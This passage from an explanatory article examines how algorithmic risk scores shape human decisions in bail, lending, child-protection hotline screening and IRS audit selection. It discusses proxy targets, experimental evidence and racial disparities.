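Green and Chen had separate groups make decisions and estimate risk, because asking deciders about risk would have made all of them think more about it, including those who saw no score. "Perceived risk" in the results is therefore a proxy based on the estimators' answers. Green and Chen assumed that deciders perceived the same risk, on average, as estimators who had read the same profile under the same conditions. They had about 18 estimates for each profile in each condition, and these typically varied by around 22 percentage points.

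### Moving along a curve or changing the curve

Green and Chen treated each decision as a probability that rises with perceived risk. If *p* is the probability of detention and *r* is perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, their equation is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *r*

*a* sets how readily people detain someone who seems to pose no risk, and *b* sets how steeply detention rises with estimated risk, *r*. If a score only corrects people's estimates, *r* changes but *a* and *b* don't, so the decision moves along the same curve. If the score changes how much risk counts, the curve itself changes. A higher *a* raises it at every level of risk, and a higher *b* makes it steeper.

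In the court setting, the score lowered *a* from −2.74 to −3.88 and raised *b* from 0.60 to 0.87. In the loan setting, it raised *a* from −4.15 to −3.41, while *b* barely changed. The table gives the resulting probabilities.

| Perceived risk | Detention, no score | Detention, with score | Loan rejection, no score | Loan rejection, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
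| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

Suppose people estimate a defendant's risk at 40 per cent without the score and 30 per cent with it. On the original curve, this correction alone would cut the chance of detention from 41.6 to 28.1 per cent. On the new curve the chance is 21.8 per cent, so the change of curve accounts for the remaining 6.3 points. The two court curves cross at a perceived risk of about 42 per cent. Participants who saw scores were more lenient below that point and stricter above it.

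In the loan setting, the two effects worked against each other. If the score lowers an applicant's perceived risk from 40 to 25 per cent, close to the average drop in the experiment, the chance of rejection would fall from about 15 to 7 per cent on the original curve. On the new curve, it is about 14 per cent, so the applicant is almost as likely to be rejected as without the score.

### Results in the two settings

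Seeing the scores made people's risk estimates more accurate in both settings. Average perceived risk fell slightly for defendants, from 40.6 to 38.9 per cent, and much more for loan applicants, from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. Deciders who saw the scores detained slightly fewer defendants than those who did not, 42.1 per cent compared with 44.5. They rejected about as many loan applicants, 23.1 per cent compared with 22.1, even though estimators who saw the scores thought the applicants were much less risky.

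To isolate the effect of the changed curves, Green and Chen ran simulations on more than 4,000 further people in each setting. They compared results when the scores changed only the estimates with results when the scores also changed the curve. Better estimates alone would have cut loan rejections from 22.2 to 14.9 per cent. With the new curve as well, the rejection rate would have been 23.2 per cent, so the change in the curve added 8.3 percentage points.

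In the court simulation, the change of curve widened the gap between Black and white detention rates from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. It lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants but only 3.0 for Black defendants. Participants saw Black defendants as riskier on average, and a steeper curve reduces detention less for defendants seen as riskier. Green and Chen also report that the gap in participants' actual decisions widened from 8.8 to 10.4 points, but the average detention rates they give for each group imply a smaller rise, from 9.0 to 9.6.

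Participants who saw risk scores did not report caring more about risk than those who did not. After the task, Green and Chen asked participants to divide 100 points among four aims that a judge or loan official might have. In the court setting, participants gave an average of 30.9 points to preventing crime through detention if they had seen no scores and 29.9 if they had. In the loan setting, they gave the likelihood of repayment an average of 41.0 points without scores and 39.3 with them. Neither difference was statistically significant. In response to another question, people who had seen scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

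Green and Chen conclude that participants did not recognise the change in their own reasoning, but participants would have given much the same answers if their priorities had never changed. If officials also fail to recognise such a change, a law that relies on them to limit a tool's influence will not work well.

### Whether the weighting really changed

The scores may instead have made people more confident in their estimates, and therefore more willing to act on them. This fits the court results, in which low-risk defendants did better and high-risk defendants did worse. Green and Chen reply that it cannot explain why participants who saw scores were also harsher on the safest loan applicants. Participants who saw scores also did not report more confidence. Green and Chen further argue that extra confidence would have the same practical effect in court, because risk would still count for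 more.

Green and Chen also considered whether the scores had influenced the estimators more than the deciders. In that case, the deciders would have thought the applicants riskier than the estimators' figures suggest, and the curve would seem to have moved when it had not. They answer that estimated risk fell for 92 per cent of loan applicants, yet almost half of these applicants were rejected more often with the score. They find it implausible that a score would push estimators and deciders in opposite directions.

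This reply is weaker than it looks. Only about 40 deciders judged each applicant in each condition, so chance alone would have raised the rejection rate for many applicants even if the scores had barely changed the deciders' opinions. People also use percentages loosely. Without the tool, estimators put the average risk of default at 38.5 per cent, although only 15.3 per cent of the applicants in the sample had defaulted. Someone might rate an applicant who seems slightly doubtful at 40 per cent, then at 25 per cent after seeing the tool's lower figures, without feeling any differently. Stated risk would then fall while rejections stayed level, as they did in the experiment.

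The way the experiment measured perceived risk could also explain some of the court result. If a score makes people's estimates more alike, the estimators' average better predicts each decider's own estimate. The fitted curve would then become steeper even if nobody's priorities had changed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that better forecasts need not produce matching decisions, but weaker evidence that the scores changed what participants valued.

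McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, offer a different account of how a tool can change preferences. In their model, much as in Albright's account of Kentucky judges, a mistake is worse for people if they made it against the tool's advice. Suppose a judge thinks needless detention and wrongful release are equally bad, and so detains anyone whose risk is above 50 per cent. If going against the tool makes a mistake feel twice as bad, the judge's threshold drops to 33 per cent when the tool advises detention and rises to 67 per cent when it advises release.

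Green and Chen's tools gave no advice, but McLaughlin and Spiess think people may treat a score as a recommendation. Their model would produce a steeper curve like the one in the court setting, but it fits the loan setting badly, because low predictions of default should have made participants more willing to approve loans. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding the score in borderline cases, where it carries little information but may still distort the decision.

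### Correction or distortion

Even if the scores led participants to give risk more weight, participants may have been giving it too little before. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if the experiment gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, including how their answers would be scored. By their count, only 10 of 39 studies that claimed to find flawed decisions with AI assistance met this condition. Green and Chen's estimators had a clear standard because their bonus depended on accuracy. The deciders were told about the competing aims, but not how many defaults to accept for each poor household helped. Their decisions can therefore show that the weight they gave to risk changed, but not which weighting was right.

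In the court setting, the change improved detention decisions by the usual measures. According to the simulations, better estimates alone would have left the accuracy of these decisions unchanged. The steeper curve raised accuracy from 57.7 to 60.4 per cent and cut the detention rate among defendants who would have caused no trouble from 27.4 to 24.2 per cent. Green and Chen put "accuracy" in quotation marks here because a detention decision is more than a forecast.

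Real judges may also respond too weakly to risk. *Man and machine* notes that in the New York data Kleinberg and colleagues studied, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They were also too harsh on low-risk people who faced serious charges. A stronger response to risk would reduce both errors, though it might also widen racial gaps.

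The case for calling the change a distortion is stronger for loans, because the programme exists to help people whom ordinary lenders consider too risky. In the simulation, the change of curve raised the rejection rate among applicants who would have repaid from 11.5 to 18.1 per cent. Green and Chen's more general objection, that a tool could change public policy without anyone debating or noticing it, applies to both settings.

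### From online participants to officials

Participants' answers had no effect on real defendants or loan applicants, and a person who has thought about bail for 20 minutes probably has less settled priorities than a judge. Green and Chen call this the main limitation of their work, but point out that judges have many of the same biases as laypeople, and that in some experiments financial professionals were more prone than laypeople to framing effects. They propose testing a tool on laypeople first, then on professionals in simulated cases, and only then in real use. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) also says that findings from online workers may not apply to experts, but that they are useful for discovering general patterns.

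No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. Green and Chen ran a smaller version of the court setting twice, in December 2019 and May 2020, with about 250 people each time. Detention rates for the same 100 defendants correlated at 0.97 across the two runs, so the participants' behaviour was at least stable. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) had tested how online participants use scores to make predictions. The scores improved their accuracy, but participants could not tell when the tool was reliable, and their responses to it showed racial bias.

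Two earlier experiments tested how people with legal training respond to risk assessments. In one, 83 law students gave a high-risk defendant a longer sentence, and a low-risk defendant a shorter one, when they saw an assessment. In the other, 340 judges were more likely to jail a poor defendant, and less likely to jail a well-off one, when they saw an assessment. Both results could mean that participants gave risk more weight, but Green and Chen point out that neither experiment separated this from a change in participants' estimates of the risk.

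Evidence from Virginia, where judges receive risk scores when sentencing people for felonies, suggests that professionals keep their other aims. Stevenson and Doleac found that higher scores led to longer sentences. But as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts, judges still showed leniency to young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) takes this as a sign that a single proxy poorly suits a task with several objectives. The judges' other considerations were not all benign. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that they gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score.

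*Man and machine* concludes from the field studies that the tools have had at most a very modest effect on judges, and finds no sign that judges rely on them too much. The Dane County trial supports this view, but its totals could have stayed nearly unchanged even if judges had begun to give risk more weight, because greater leniency towards low-risk defendants would offset greater severity towards high-risk ones. To detect such a change, a trial would need to collect professionals' risk estimates as well as their decisions.

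## Screening calls to child-protection hotlines

Researchers studying child protection have had notes and transcripts of professionals discussing real cases, which most researchers studying courts have not had. In one county, they also had hospital records showing what happened to the children afterwards.

American child-protection agencies handle about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). They cannot visit every family, so a hotline worker or a small team decides, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator (screen the report in) or not (screen it out). An unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic, but failing to investigate can leave a child in danger. In California, most children whom investigators first confirmed as victims between 2014 and 2019 had already appeared in a report that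 nobody investigated.

### How the Allegheny tool works

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires an investigation whenever a caller alleges abuse as the law defines it, so the tool matters only for other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. These made up 79 per cent of reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

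Call screeners could already look up a family in the county's records, but they had little guidance on how to use what they found, and the county could not check whether they had looked. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) points out that screeners also never learned what became of the families. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan were on the team that built the tool.

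The software uses hundreds of facts about everyone named in a report, including earlier reports, court and jail records, and the child's birth record. It does not use race. The first version contained two statistical models. One predicted whether the county would remove the child from home, and the other predicted whether somebody would report the child again. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score across both models and all the children in the report.

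If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the software also displayed a flag, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out. Later versions replace the number with a notice in high-risk cases and recommend screening out some low-scoring reports about older children. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence their decision whether to seek a child's removal.

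### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The county later dropped the second model. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), published by the county, explains that a high score for being reported again could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now predicts only whether a court will order the child removed from the home within two years if the county investigates.

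A child's removal from home is stronger evidence of danger than another phone call, but it is still an official decision. The data count a child as safe if nobody discovers the abuse, and as endangered if officials remove the child needlessly. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* blurs the difference between removal and harm by describing the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience "harm within two years".

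The score also does not estimate what an investigation would achieve. A child may be at high risk whether or not an investigator visits.

### When the software showed the wrong score

After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been miscalculating some scores because database searches had returned zeros for families that had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared the score each report should have had with the score the screener saw. Their data cover 12,680 reports from before the launch and 10,946 from August 2016 to December 2017, all of them cases where screeners had a choice.

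The tool changed decisions. Among reports that deserved a high-risk flag, the share that screeners sent for investigation rose from 65 to 77 per cent, while among the rest it fell from 61 to 49 per cent. Investigators also accepted more of the investigated families for services, 17 per cent compared with 14.

Screeners sent families with understated scores, such as a 19 shown as a 14, for investigation more often than families with the same true score and a correct display. The odds of investigation were about 70 per cent higher, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 63 per cent, so screeners were not simply trusting the display. Investigators then accepted more of these families for services, so the extra caution appears to have been justified. When a report deserved a flag, screeners were also about as likely to send it for investigation whether or not the flag appeared.

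Screeners' responses to the opposite error show some sign of automation bias. In 41 cases the software displayed a flag that the family's true score did not warrant. Screeners investigated these families more often than similar unflagged ones, and those investigations led less often to services or a reopened case. But 41 cases are too few to be conclusive, and the flag was not purely advisory, because a screener who disagreed with it had to persuade a supervisor.

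Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in this natural experiment. The scoring fault did not affect reports at random, so families with understated scores may have been riskier in ways that any careful screener would have noticed. Most of the errors were also small. Among reports that should have had a flag, only about a tenth of the scores were wrong by more than five points, and screeners often saw a fairly high score anyway. Scores too low for a flag came with no recommendation, so screeners had none to override. The study shows that screeners did not follow the score blindly, but it cannot reliably measure how often they caught mistakes.

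The screeners had an advantage over many users of such software because they could still open the correct records. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in a large, unnamed Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and they sent an investigator in about 30 per cent of cases. The tool used only past records, not the current allegation, to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. The chance of removal was below 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at a score of 15, and 48 per cent at a score of 20.

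The trial covered 4,681 children. A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups, and the household stayed in that group if somebody reported it again. Teams could see the scores for only one group. They were free to ignore the scores, but they mentioned them in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where scores were available.

Grimon and Mills measured results with statewide hospital records, so the agency's own decisions could not directly alter the measure of success. They counted six kinds of hospital visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial.

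| Type of visit | Visits per 100 children without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.585 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. None of the six results meets that standard, although all six differences are in the same direction. An index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. The share of children with the very worst records fell from about 1.5 to 0.6 per cent. Grimon and Mills had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index or the comparison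 of the worst cases. The trial is therefore good evidence that the tool helped, but the size of the fall in injuries, estimated at 21 per cent, is uncertain.

The results on inequality are weaker. Without the tool, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families had worse hospital records than other children. The tool appeared to shrink these gaps by half or more, but the reductions could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result on inequality, but the researchers withdrew it after tracing it to a problem with a software command.

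Among families with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the tool, the two rates were similar. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23 children.

### Why outcomes improved when workers did not follow the score

When the teams had the tool, they investigated different children, but they did not investigate more families or become more likely to investigate children with high scores. The children they screened out later had fewer worrying hospital visits than those screened out by teams without scores. Investigators sent by teams with scores found an injured child in about 11 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for teams without scores.

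Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' meeting notes. When teams had the tool, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody. They also more often used words that marked a change or an emergency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion took at least 15 minutes. The researchers suggest that the score saved teams from piecing together a long family history and let them focus more on the current allegation.

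A team may also have good reason to pass over a child with a high score. Suppose one child has a 40 per cent risk of harm, but a social worker already visits every week, so a new investigation would lower the risk only to 38 per cent. Another child has a 15 per cent risk because a violent adult has just moved in, and an investigation would lower it to 5 per cent. A ranking by risk puts the first child ahead, but investigating the second would prevent five times as much harm. Repeat visits were common in the trial county, where within the previous year the agency had already investigated 30 per cent of the children with the highest score.

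On this account, a poor target variable did little damage because people treated the score as a summary of the past and pursued the agency's goal themselves. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, this rule would have done no better than the teams that had the scores, and it would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. By contrast, most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did worse when they departed from their tool.

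The explanation is incomplete because Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on a screen might have reminded the teams to think about family history. Results also differ between places. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score with the case file. Decisions there did change with the score. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial gaps widened.

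### What workers made of the scores

Allegheny's screeners were unenthusiastic at first. Several complained that the software was slow and sometimes timed out, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), which recommended that the county do more to win over its staff. Many caseworkers had little information about how the tool produced its scores, according to the consulting firm CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare*. They made up their own theories and sometimes worked together to reverse-engineer the tool.

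Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high or very low scores and ignored those in the middle of the range. When a score conflicted with their own view, they explained it away by saying that the tool relied too much on old records and did not account for the circumstances. They did not object in principle to using a score, but they rarely changed a decision to match it.

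These caseworkers do not seem to be under heavy pressure to agree with the software. But pressure also depends on the procedure, and in Allegheny, disagreeing with a flag takes more work than agreeing with it. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, most of the tool's effect on screening came from high-scoring reports, which are investigated by default.

### Race and the agency's own past decisions

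Critics of these tools object most strongly to the data. Most of the Colorado model's predictive power comes from past contact with the agency, and agencies investigate some communities far more than others. In Allegheny County, 13.5 per cent of residents are Black, but more than half of all reports involve a Black child. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* argues that a risk score can make caseworkers' biases look neutral, since a caseworker's opinion sometimes explains most of the variation in which children are removed.

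A different target variable would not fully solve this problem. New York City built its model from cases in which a child was severely harmed, but a family's score still partly reflects earlier investigations that found nothing, according to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing*. An investigation that finds nothing can therefore help justify another.

Fogliato and colleagues calculated what would happen if Allegheny's tool made the decisions alone and the number of reports investigated stayed the same. It would screen in 66 per cent of reports involving Black children and 51 per cent of other reports, a gap of 15 percentage points. Screeners using the tool screened in 62 and 53 per cent respectively, a gap of 9 points, which was the same as before the tool was introduced.

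The tool's developers reply that critics should compare it with what screeners did before, since the county never meant the software to decide alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that the racial gap in screening fell by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9, after the tool was introduced. The gap in removals within three months fell by about half, though the result was only marginally significant. The two studies probably disagree partly because they cover different years. Neither used random assignment. Yearly figures in the developers' paper show that the overall screening gap dropped sharply in 2016 and then widened again, and that the improvement lasted only among high-scoring reports.

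Rittenhouse and colleagues also answer the worry that a smaller gap might leave more children in danger. The share of reports that screeners dismissed, only for the county to remove a child within six months, fell by 22 per cent for white children and 11 per cent for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18 per cent for both. But removals and confirmed allegations are themselves decisions by the authorities, so these figures do not fully resolve the concerns of critics who distrust those decisions. The county also changed other policies when it adopted the tool, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) attributes the narrower gaps to the tool and these policies together.

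Broader data give some support to both sides. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) covers more than a million investigations in 121 counties. Where agencies adopted risk models, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among poor children and those at high risk.

### Official support and an open inquiry

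Allegheny County still uses the tool and advises other places on similar tools. The federal government has also become more favourable to them. In March 2026 the Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency responsible for child welfare, published a brief on the opportunities for predictive risk modelling, according to the think tank FREOPP. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article hostile to the tools, describes a $6 million federal programme to pilot predictive analytics in up to ten state, territorial or tribal agencies. Applications closed in July 2026. The article also states that a federal inquiry into whether Allegheny's tool discriminates against disabled people has been open since 2022 and has published no findings.

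## Choosing whom to audit for tax

The Colorado tool predicted removals from home, an imperfect stand-in for harm, but social workers read the score and then decided for themselves. Low-income Americans have little such protection when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, audits them. Software selects most of the low-income returns that are audited, and no official reviews the selection, so the people who decide what the software looks for largely decide whom the agency audits.

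### How the IRS picks returns

Americans calculate their own income tax and report it on a return. In an audit, the IRS asks for evidence that the return is right. It audited only about 0.3 per cent of filers for the 2021 tax year, according to *What are your chances of being audited* (Sahadi, 2026).

The IRS keeps most of its selection methods secret so that taxpayers cannot game them. Since the 1970s it has used statistical models that estimate how likely a return is to be wrong, along with fixed rules and tips from informants. A separate system, the Dependent Database, handles most audits of people who claim the earned income tax credit (EITC). The credit supports working people on low and middle incomes, and the government pays out in cash any amount above the tax they owe. The amount of the credit depends on earnings and the number of children, and each child must live with the claimant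 for more than half the year. In 2014 the average credit was $2,122.

The Dependent Database compares returns with other records, such as birth certificates and custody rulings, and applies rules and risk scores. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, report that the database selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns the IRS audited for 2014. The IRS conducted 94 per cent of its audits of EITC claimants by post, and in about two-thirds of them it withheld the refund until the audit ended.

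ProPublica's *Who's More Likely to Be Audited* describes one such audit. Natassia Smick and her husband earned about $33,000 in 2017 and expected a refund that included about $2,000 from the EITC. Six months after she filed, the IRS gave her 30 days to prove, among other things, that her four-year-old had lived with her. It then told her it might need until the following February to review her reply.

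The IRS also audits a small random sample of taxpayers almost line by line. Random selection avoids the problem that made bail records hard to use, because the agency learns about errors in returns that nobody suspected. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 72,000 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. The share of people who understated their tax by more than $200 rose with income, and the average understatement was largest among the top tenth of earners.

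In 2014 the IRS selected people on the lowest incomes for ordinary audits at a higher rate than any other group except those earning nearly $1 million. The mismatch between audits and evasion may be larger than it looks, since random audits miss some evasion by the rich.

### Two returns

Suppose the IRS can audit only one of two returns. Return A has a 60 per cent chance of a $1,000 error, and return B has a 20 per cent chance of a $20,000 error. Software that ranks returns by the likelihood of an error picks A, but software that ranks them by the expected amount of the error picks B, because 20 per cent of $20,000 is $4,000 and 60 per cent of $1,000 is $600.

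Audit costs can reverse the ranking again. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the IRS spends about $23 to audit an ordinary EITC return and $370 to audit one with substantial business income. If auditing A costs $23 and auditing B costs $370, A yields about $26 of expected tax per dollar spent and B yields $11. For the $370 needed to audit B, the IRS could audit 16 returns like A and expect to find $9,600.

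All these rankings use the same forecasts, so better forecasting could not settle which one to use. A manager who wants to avoid auditing honest people should prefer A, since four out of five audits like B find nothing wrong, but one with a fixed number of audits and a revenue target should prefer B.

### Likelihood or amount

Black and colleagues ran this comparison on the random audits. They trained some models to predict whether a return understated tax by more than $200, and others to predict the amount. Each model then selected the top 0.644 per cent of taxpayers, or about 1.1 million people, to match the average audit rate for the period. The first model in the table resembles the type the IRS has historically used. A random forest is a more flexible method that combines many decision trees.

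| Model | What it predicts | Unpaid tax found | Audits that find nothing | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Likelihood | $6.07bn | 12.8% | $0.21bn |
| Random forest | Likelihood | $3.05bn | 3.5% | $0.08bn |
| Random forest | Amount | $10.22bn | 23.3% | $0.50bn |

When the random forest predicted the likelihood of an error, only 3.5 per cent of its audits found nothing, but it raised half as much money as the cruder model and selected nobody from the top fifth of earners. Errors on high-income returns are harder to predict, so a model that targets near-certain errors tends to select people with lower incomes. When the random forest predicted the size of the error instead, it found more than three times as much unpaid tax and shifted audits towards high earners.

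The researchers also tried keeping the target variable and adding a fairness rule. One rule required the model to audit honest taxpayers at the same rate in every income group, and to do the same for dishonest taxpayers. Revenue fell from $3.05 billion to $0.53 billion, and the model still selected too few of the highest earners. A simpler rule, that audit rates must never fall as income rises, reduced revenue by only $50 million, but it could not match the gain from changing the target.

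All these results assume a fixed number of audits. When Black and colleagues instead fixed the budget at $125 million, the random forest that predicted amounts found only $2.2 billion, because its audits were so expensive that the money ran out early. The one that predicted likelihood found $3.7 billion. Ranking returns by expected yield per dollar found far more, up to $21.1 billion, but almost all the people audited had low incomes.

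This makes a strong financial case for auditing the poor, but these audits cost little partly because the IRS chooses to do them by post and treats a failure to reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite research in which up to 75 per cent of EITC postal audits went against taxpayers because the letter never reached them, they did not answer, or their answer was insufficient. The simulation also leaves out what an audit costs the taxpayer.

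The older type of model selected high earners for audit more often than low earners, so it probably did not cause the high audit rate among the poor. The separate system for tax credits is a more likely explanation.

### Race and the tax credit

Elzayn and colleagues examined about 148 million returns for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each filer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. About 12 per cent of Americans are Black, so the starting odds are 12 to 88. If a surname is three times as common among Black people as among others, the odds become 36 to 88, a probability of 29 per cent. If the neighbourhood triples the odds again, they become 108 to 88, or 55 per cent. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent among people of the same race, which is probably untrue, but estimates from neighbourhood alone gave similar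 results.

The researchers then used two methods to set a lower and an upper bound on the gap in audit rates. The first counts a filer with a 55 per cent probability of being Black as 0.55 of a Black taxpayer and 0.45 of a non-Black one, which blurs the two groups and understates the gap. The second fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1. It overstates the gap if distinctively Black names and neighbourhoods are associated with poverty, which also attracts audits. A check against North Carolina voter records, which include race, confirmed that the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it.

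The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24 per cent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent of everyone else.

In the researchers' main breakdown, about 70 per cent of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers arises because the IRS audited Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit more often than other claimants (3.00 per cent against 1.04 per cent). Other ways of dividing the gap put that share anywhere from 32 to 83 per cent. Only about a fifth of the gap in the main breakdown arises because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits claimants more than other people. Black claimants did tend to have larger underpayments, but the IRS audited them more often than other claimants at every level of underpayment.

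Elzayn and colleagues suspected that the cause was what the system was designed to find. Government documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who claim credits they are not entitled to, regardless of other errors on their returns. The researchers used the random audits to train one model to predict wrongly claimed credits and another to predict all unpaid tax. Each model selected 1.45 per cent of EITC claimants, about the actual audit rate.

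| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | not comparable |
| Predicted wrongly claimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

Changing the target from wrongly claimed credits to total unpaid tax reversed the racial gap and raised the average underpayment among the chosen returns by about 70 per cent. This happened because the two targets favour different kinds of error. An audit of a credit can recover no more than the credit is worth, but hidden income has no such limit. Some business owners hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the EITC, and they are disproportionately not Black. Of the returns chosen for total unpaid tax, 84 per cent understated business income and 4 per cent wrongly claimed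 a child or other dependant. Of those chosen for credits, 31 per cent understated business income and 33 per cent wrongly claimed a dependant.

Among Black claimants, 27 per cent made mistakes about dependants, compared with 16 per cent of others. One likely cause is that fewer Black couples marry. The rules prevent someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child.

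The target explains only part of the gap. Even a selector that knew exactly who had wrongly claimed credits would have audited Black claimants more often, but by 1.1 percentage points instead of the actual 2.0. Prediction errors probably account for some of the difference. For example, the IRS uses birth certificates to check family ties, and certificates for children on Black taxpayers' returns more often lack information about the father.

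The IRS model is confidential, so the researchers had to infer its target. Their credit model closely reproduces the actual racial gap, which is good evidence that they inferred it correctly. The simulations are weaker evidence about which target is best, because they leave out aims such as deterring other people from cheating.

### Predicting cost in place of need

Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar problem in the extra-care software that underrated Black patients' needs because it predicted cost. The software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, so a routine accuracy test would have shown no fault. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, the figure for Black patients receiving extra help could have risen from 17.7 to 46.5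 per cent. That rise is best read as the effect of removing the disparity, not a measured result of changing what the software predicted.

Obermeyer and colleagues also changed the target to a measure closer to patients' health needs, which reduced the bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that their corrected version made fairer and more accurate predictions. Their evidence came from one program at one academic medical centre, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

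If the health system really wanted to find the sickest patients, its managers could accept a new target without giving anything up. The IRS, by contrast, had reasons to want what its software was set to find.

### Why the IRS concentrated on credits

Elzayn and colleagues trace the high audit rate for EITC claimants to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement. Officials have estimated that around a quarter of EITC payments are improper, meaning they go to people who do not qualify or are for the wrong amount.

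Federal law requires agencies to measure improper payments and sets a goal of keeping the rate below 10 per cent. The IRS missed this goal, according to *Assessment of Fiscal Year 2024 Compliance With Improper Payment Reporting Requirements* (2025) by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax. But Elzayn and colleagues point out that the law in effect requires only some research audits to measure the problem. It does not fix the number of ordinary EITC audits, and Congress has not ordered the IRS to put wrongly claimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. Managers who must publish an error rate for credits every year have a reason to try to lower it. This explains the pressure on the agency better than it justifies focusing audits on those credits.

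The low cost of postal audits is a better defence. At the costs given above, an average audit chosen for total unpaid tax would cost about $345, compared with about $33 for one chosen for credits. The extra $310 would uncover about $4,200 more in unpaid tax, before appeals and uncollected debts, so it is worth spending if Congress provides the money. With a fixed budget, however, the IRS could do about ten credit audits for the price of one of the more expensive audits. The ten would probably find more in total, even if each additional audit found less than the last. Elzayn and colleagues accept that a new target would probably mean fewer EITC audits in the short term. They suggest the IRS could eventually check more business income by post.

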